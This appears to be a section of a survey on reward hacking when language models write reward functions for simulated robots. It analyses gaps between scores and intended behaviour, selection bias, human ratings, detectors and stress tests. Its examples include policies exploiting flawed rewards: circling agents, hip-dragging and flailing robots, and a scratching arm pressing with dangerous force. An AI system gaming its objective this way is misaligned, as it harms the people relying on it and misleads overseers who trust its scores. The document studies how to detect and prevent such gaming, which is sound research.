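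Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the reward pays 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the robot may skip the kitchen, but it can never earn more by leaving the owner worse off. If the reward pays only for the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns 1 and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. Paying 1 for every room when their values differ is safe if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the robot earns more for cleaning the attic and bedroom, which are worth 2.5 together, than for cleaning the kitchen.

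Safe omissions like these become very rare once the policy can vary freely. A policy's return is a sum of the rewards $R(s,a)$, each weighted by how often the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. If two rewards rank policies differently, some small change to the policy will usually raise one sum and lower the other. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all policies, including those that choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, so it doesn't strictly cover a robot with continuous joint angles, but it gives little reason to expect a generated reward to be unhackable.

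The result is milder for a finite set of policies. Except in a degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects, there is always a reward that differs from the true one but never reverses its ranking of the policies. One Eureka search compares at most 80 finished policies, so a fitness function $F$ can be imperfect and still rank those 80 correctly, though the theorem doesn't show that any particular $F$ does.

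The definition counts any possible bad switch, even one that training may never make. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, proposes a test based on the outcome. The test starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and requires the written reward to correlate with the true reward in the situations that arise under that policy. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the written reward earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues.

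Even a high correlation leaves room for hacking, because the two rewards can differ without limit in situations the base policy never reaches. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, show how the risk grows as the new policy moves away from the base policy. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from the base policy's average, and let $r$ be their correlation. If the new policy gains $g$ on the written reward, its gain on the true reward is at least

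$$r\,g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{D - g^2}$$

where $D$ (the chi-squared divergence) measures how differently the two policies spend their time. With $r = 0.9$, $g = 2$ and $D = 8$, the true gain is at least 0.93. With $D = 40$, the bound falls to −0.82, so the policy may have become worse. The bound doesn't apply at all if the new policy enters situations that the base policy never visits. Eureka trains its policies from scratch, and nothing keeps them close to a policy that people already trust.

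### Three gaps between score and task

In a Eureka-style search, a policy can look better than it is because of the generated reward, the fitness function or the simulator.

A reward gap exists when a policy earns a high return under the generated reward but a low fitness score $F$. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, found one on DoorKey-8×8, a grid-world task in which an agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. A generated reward gave 0.02 points for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, reaching the goal in about 5% of episodes. Two hundred steps forward earn 4 points, while the environment gives at most 1 for reaching the goal. A search that ranks candidates by $F$ would probably drop this reward, but only after wasting a training run on it.

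A fitness gap exists when a policy scores well on $F$ but doesn't do what people wanted. Ranking by $F$ makes this worse, since the search keeps any reward whose policy exploits $F$. For example, the Go1 robot's $F$ measured only speed, and the robot ran with its hip dragging along the ground.

The third problem is a simulator gap, where the policy does well only because the simulated physics are wrong. Skalse and colleagues mention Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-dimensional runner that learned to cartwheel and beat earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator. The Go1's gait probably depended on simulated contact as well, so one policy can have more than one of these problems.

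*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines the simulator gap in the same form as reward hacking. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the return of a policy in the simulator and $J_{T'}(\pi)$ its return in the real world, under the same reward. The simulator is exploitable if two policies exist with

$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi)$$

The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable for large sets of policies, as it is for rewards. For finite sets, the result is worse than for rewards, because the conditions that guarantee a safe imperfect reward don't guarantee a safe imperfect simulator. Return is linear in the reward, but a change in the physics alters everything that happens afterwards, so its effect on the return isn't linear. These results concern whether a reversal exists, not how likely a particular search is to find one.

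### Selection bias, and what retraining removes

A score can also be too high through luck alone. Take $n$ equally good reward functions, and let training noise add a normally distributed error $\varepsilon_i$, with a standard deviation of 1, to each score. The best of them looks better than it is by

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\varepsilon_1, \ldots, \varepsilon_n)\right]$$

| Candidates | Expected overestimate of the best (standard deviations) |
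|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.77 |
| 80 | 2.43 |
| 400 | 2.97 |

If every candidate's true success rate is 60% and the noise is 10 percentage points, the best of 16 will have a measured success rate of about 78%, and the best of 80 about 84%. New training runs with the winning reward will still average 60%. Ma and colleagues therefore trained new policies with Eureka's winning rewards, so their final scores exclude the lucky runs.

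Real candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. The share of the lead that remains after retraining roughly equals the share of the variance in scores that comes from the reward functions. Wang and colleagues estimated this share by training on each of five generated rewards with each of five random seeds. On DoorKey-8×8 it was 96%, so a single training run is a good guide to a reward's quality. On Hopper, a one-legged simulated robot, it was 7%, so most of a winner's lead would be luck. These estimates are rough because they use only 25 runs per task, and the interval for Hopper is 0 to 63%.

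Retraining can't correct a wrong $F$. Suppose that 80 candidates are equally good by people's standards, and that $F$ scores some too high and others too low, again with a standard deviation of 1. The winner's score will be too high by about 2.4 standard deviations, as before. But retraining with new seeds will reproduce this error, because the policy does earn that score, for example by dragging its hip. A longer search also makes the error larger. Detecting it requires a different measure of the behaviour.

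### Two people watch the robots

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (BIRD) checked its benchmark scores by having two of its researchers rate 257 video clips from 22 tasks. Each clip showed one episode of a trained policy. The raters gave each clip one score for completion (whether the robot did the task) and, except on the Gym MuJoCo tasks, one for naturalness (whether it did the task in the way the rater expected). The raters read the task description but didn't know which method had produced the policy.

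The table compares the completion ratings with the benchmark scores for the same episodes, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Suite | Clips | Rank correlation (95% interval) | Average score | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.78 (0.60 to 0.89) | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Gym MuJoCo | 41 | 0.57 (0.38 to 0.72) | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.36 (0.00 to 0.76) | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.47) | 0.33 | 0.10 |

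The weak correlations on the last two suites seem to have opposite causes. On Assistax, where a robot helps a person, the raters gave higher scores than the benchmark did. They saw the arm reach the person and hold a plausible pose, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool touched its target, so the benchmark had better information. On HumanoidBench, the benchmark scores were higher than the raters' because its reference reward gives credit for upright forward movement that the raters didn't regard as walking.

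Of the 67 HumanoidBench policies, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The robots flailed instead of walking or crawling. Over the whole suite, the raters gave the lowest possible naturalness score in 70 of their 73 ratings, and they marked all 73 as high-confidence.

Reinforcement learning often finds strange solutions, so the learning algorithm might have caused the problem. To rule this out, the BIRD researchers wrote two policies by hand, one in which the robot hops while facing backwards and one in which it rocks in place. Both earned about as much reference reward as the trained policies. The reward for walking multiplies terms for an upright posture, a forward speed near 1 metre per second and low effort, but it doesn't specify which way the robot faces or how it uses its legs. Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent, R* and ERA-S ranked candidates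 by this reference reward on HumanoidBench, so for them the flaw was a fitness gap.

The most worrying case is a robot that scratches a patient's arm. Its policy scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kg. The researchers judge that this would cause severe pain, citing an international safety standard. The reference reward includes terms for contact force, but the return adds up rewards over 1,000 steps, so a short spike can have little effect on the total.

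There were only two raters, and both had a stake in the results because they wrote the paper and knew its purpose. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.83 for completion, on the 24 clips that both rated, but only 0.54 for naturalness, on 17 clips. The exact correlations in the table could therefore change with other raters. The main negative result is much more secure, because the hopping and rocking policies show the flaw in the reference reward without any ratings, and the force of 3 kilonewtons was measured rather than rated.

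Unnatural movement also isn't always a failure. Someone who needs a robot to cover ground may not mind how it moves, but nobody wants a crushed arm. The problem wasn't universal either. Of the 75 clips rated high for completion, 11 (15%) got low ratings for naturalness.

The BIRD researchers point out that task descriptions usually specify the goal but little about how to achieve it. They expect stronger reward designers to widen the gap between score and naturalness unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback. The selection arithmetic makes this plausible, but they didn't test it, because the same model wrote all the rewards.

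Their data suggest that re-checking only the ratings a reviewer marked as uncertain, to save effort, could miss others that are just as inaccurate. Low-confidence ratings were 0.27 from the benchmark score on average, medium-confidence ratings 0.32, and high-confidence ratings 0.19, though the differences between the three groups could be due to chance.

### Misleading scores elsewhere in training

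*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) describes related failures in one simulated humanoid trained over four stages on a laptop graphics card. The paper has a single author with no institutional affiliation. It reports one training seed and no tests on a real robot, and Bora doesn't say that a language model wrote the rewards. The paper can't show how common these failures are, but it gives enough detail to show how each one happened.

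In one case, Bora had removed a penalty on twisting the waist, and the waist then stayed at its 45° limit for every step of the test. The robot still earned a higher reward than it did with the corrected policy (27.4 compared with 25.7) and fell less often (2.8% compared with 5.3%), so someone who looked only at the logs would have chosen the policy that kept the waist twisted.

Another case involved a curriculum, which makes the task harder each time the policy passes a test. The robot had to lift one leg, and the test required an average joint error below 0.25 radians. The hip of the lifting leg missed its target by 59°, or 1.03 radians, but the average ran over ten joints and the whole motion. If the miss lasted for 30% of the motion, it added only

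$$\frac{0.3 \times 1.03}{10} \approx 0.03$$

radians to the average. The policy passed every test while keeping both feet on the ground. Bora recommends testing the largest error instead, along with direct evidence of success, such as almost no force under the lifted foot.

Some of the numbers were wrong even without any exploitation. During training, the policy adds random noise to its actions to explore. A measure of foot height reached 61 to 69% of its target because the noise was tipping the foot onto its toe. Without the noise, the foot never lifted. A search that takes $F$ from training episodes could have the same problem.

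In a test of balance, a sideways push of 0.5 metres per second knocked over 88% of the robots, while a push of 2.0 metres per second from the same side knocked over 50%. The simulator had restarted all the robots together, so every push hit them at the same point in their stride. Testing more robots would not have corrected this error. Once Bora varied the timing, the share of walking robots that fell rose steadily with the size of the push, from 3% to 47%.

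### Ranking stored trajectories

CARD's comparison of stored successes and failures takes the least compute of the behavioural checks because it needs no new training. It can reveal a reward gap only for behaviour that someone has already recorded. For example, a recording of the agent walking in circles would expose the 0.02 bonus on DoorKey-8×8.

The check can't reveal a fitness gap if the labels come from $F$. A stored episode of a humanoid hopping backwards would then count as a success, and the check would favour reward functions that give hopping a high score.

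There is only weak evidence that the check is useful with strong language models, since the version tested in BIRD rejected nothing. That version was also easy to pass, because a reward only had to score an expert policy higher than a random one. In an analysis of curriculum tests, Bora advises counting rejections, because a test that everything passes provides no information about quality.

### Diagnostics during training

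Wang and colleagues tried to detect bad rewards from the training record. In their main experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 writes a reward, PPO trains on it for a trial run of 500 episodes, and simple rules flag possible problems. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, the next prompt to Claude includes a warning about reward hacking. If both are below 0.1, the prompt includes a warning that the reward may be too weak. Claude can revise the reward up to three times before the full training run.

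The complete method raised the success rate on DoorKey-8×8 from 58.3% for a single attempt to 97.6%. On KeyCorridor, another grid-world task with a key, it rose from 31.2% to 86.7%. Wang and colleagues then removed parts of the feedback to find out what had helped:

| Feedback between attempts | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Numbers and a fixed list of common failures | 87.6% | 70.7% |
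| Numbers, list and warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Much of the gain came from the fixed list, which doesn't depend on what happens in training. The warnings may also have helped, but with ten seeds the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

In a stricter comparison, the language model received the same list and a full description of the environment for its first attempt. Across three language models and two tasks, revision changed the success rate by −5.6 to +15.7 percentage points, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In another control, Claude wrote two rewards and then revised the better one twice, without any warnings. This approach did at least as well on average as the diagnostic method, with the same number of calls and episodes. Wang and colleagues therefore do not claim that diagnosis beats ordinary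 search.

The rules also raise false alarms. In a small test with three seeds, removing the reward-hacking rule increased success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%, probably because the rule had been triggering unnecessary revisions. The clearest failure was on running tasks that have no success signal. The program recorded success as zero while the return was around 2,000, so the rule flagged reward hacking every time, and Claude responded by removing useful parts of the reward. Replacing the rule with one that followed the trend in returns stopped the false alarms but didn't clearly improve the policies.

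Rules of this kind detect a reward gap by comparing the reward with a success measure assumed to be correct, so they would not flag a flailing humanoid whose success score is high.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, tested a broader set of six detectors across 15 environments. On 2,156 episodes labelled by experts, 78.4% of the episodes the detectors flagged were real cases, and the detectors found 81.7% of all real cases. This accuracy is useful for deciding which videos to watch, though the detectors' thresholds were also chosen by cross-validation on these episodes. Two of the detectors compare the written reward with the true one, so they can't find a fitness gap for someone whose best measure is $F$. Another flags scores far outside the normal range, which could catch a simulator exploit like Half-Cheetah's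 cartwheel but would also flag a real breakthrough.

### Testing the evaluator with bad policies

The hopping and rocking policies are an example of stress-testing an evaluator, where a designer writes plainly wrong behaviour and checks whether it scores low. The test takes only one episode per policy and can reveal a fitness gap before any search begins. For a walking task, the designer might try a robot that hops, slides on its knees or falls forward at the finish.

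An evaluator can also reject good behaviour. One of Bora's tests required the lifted foot to spend 50% of the swing in the air, but the reference motion, at the half size used in early training, achieved only about 30%, so a policy that did what the designer wanted was unlikely to pass. Running a known good motion through the evaluator would have exposed the problem in one episode.

Gym-Anything for Robotics showed that the same idea works on simulators, using an agent that tried to break the scenes. The defects it finds are part of the simulator gap, but it can find only behaviour that is wrong by the rules of the simulation. It would miss a floor that is too soft but behaves consistently.

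The evidence for stress tests consists of a few clear cases and includes no estimate of how many faults the tests miss. A failed test proves that the evaluator has a fault, but an evaluator can pass and still have faults that nobody thought to test for.

### Measures kept out of the search

On the scratching task, measuring contact force exposed a problem that the reference reward had missed. The scratching policy also scored poorly on a separate Assistax reward based on human preferences. The search did not use either measure to rank candidates, so it could not exploit them. Held-out measures like these are the most direct way to find a fitness gap, provided they measure the right quantity.

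How a measure is summarised matters as much as what it measures. If a robot presses with 20 newtons for 999 steps and 3,000 newtons for one, averaging dilutes the dangerous spike to about 23 newtons, and only the maximum shows it. The same dilution hid the humanoid's missing leg lift.

A measure is no longer held out once the search uses it. Adding a force limit to $F$ would make the scratching robot safer, and should be done before deployment. But the search could then exploit whatever the limit leaves out, such as how fast the tool moves over the skin, so the designer needs a new measure for the final check. DrEureka's safety instruction changed what GPT-4 proposed but not $F$. Measures of torso height and motor torque, kept out of the ranking, could have shown whether later rounds were drifting back towards an unsafe gait.

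A simulator's force readings are only as accurate as its model of contact, so a simulated floor that is too soft can hide a hard landing. Detecting errors like this requires a sensor on the real robot, or at least a second simulator with different physics.

### Does readable code make oversight easier?

Supporters of the method argue that people can inspect generated rewards because they are code. People can spot some mistakes by reading the code, such as a term that adds a distance it should subtract, and software can find others. Wang and colleagues saw rewards that used the wrong numbers for actions or referred to variables that didn't exist. When the prompt described the environment in full, every first and final reward passed an automatic check for such errors.

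These are all faults in the generated reward. Finding a reward gap by reading the code is much harder, because the reader also has to predict what behaviour training will produce. A bonus of 0.02 for stepping forward looks harmless until the reader multiplies it by the length of an episode. People who design rewards also make this kind of mistake, as most participants in the study by Booth and colleagues did.

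Good generated rewards often differ from human-written ones, as many of Eureka's did on IsaacGym, so a difference alone doesn't show that a generated reward is bad. On Meta-World, BIRD's generated rewards stayed close to the reference reward. On four of the Gym MuJoCo tasks, their EPIC distances from it were larger, at 0.3 to 0.45, which correspond to correlations of about 0.82 to 0.60. Over five rounds on those tasks, Eureka's and RDA's rewards moved further from the reference.

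A reward's distance from the reference was almost unrelated to how well it worked. The correlation between distance and the ranking of benchmark scores was −0.08 on Meta-World and 0.08 on Gym MuJoCo. A large distance is therefore not a sign of trouble. Even a very small one would give limited reassurance, because the BIRD researchers measured distance on the states that a competent policy visits. Two rewards can agree on those states and still disagree about a robot that hops backwards. Liu, Sun and Zheng identify this weakness in correlations measured under a base policy.

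The HumanoidBench result is even stronger evidence against the readability argument. People wrote that reference reward and anyone could read it, yet it rewarded robots for hopping backwards and rocking in place. Readable code made the fault easy to explain once someone had seen the behaviour, but didn't prevent it.

Reading $F$ is probably more useful than reading the generated reward, because $F$ is usually shorter and a reader can ask what it leaves out without predicting how training will go. The Go1's $F$ measured speed but not posture, so before the search trained any policy, someone could have asked what would stop the robot from dragging its hip.
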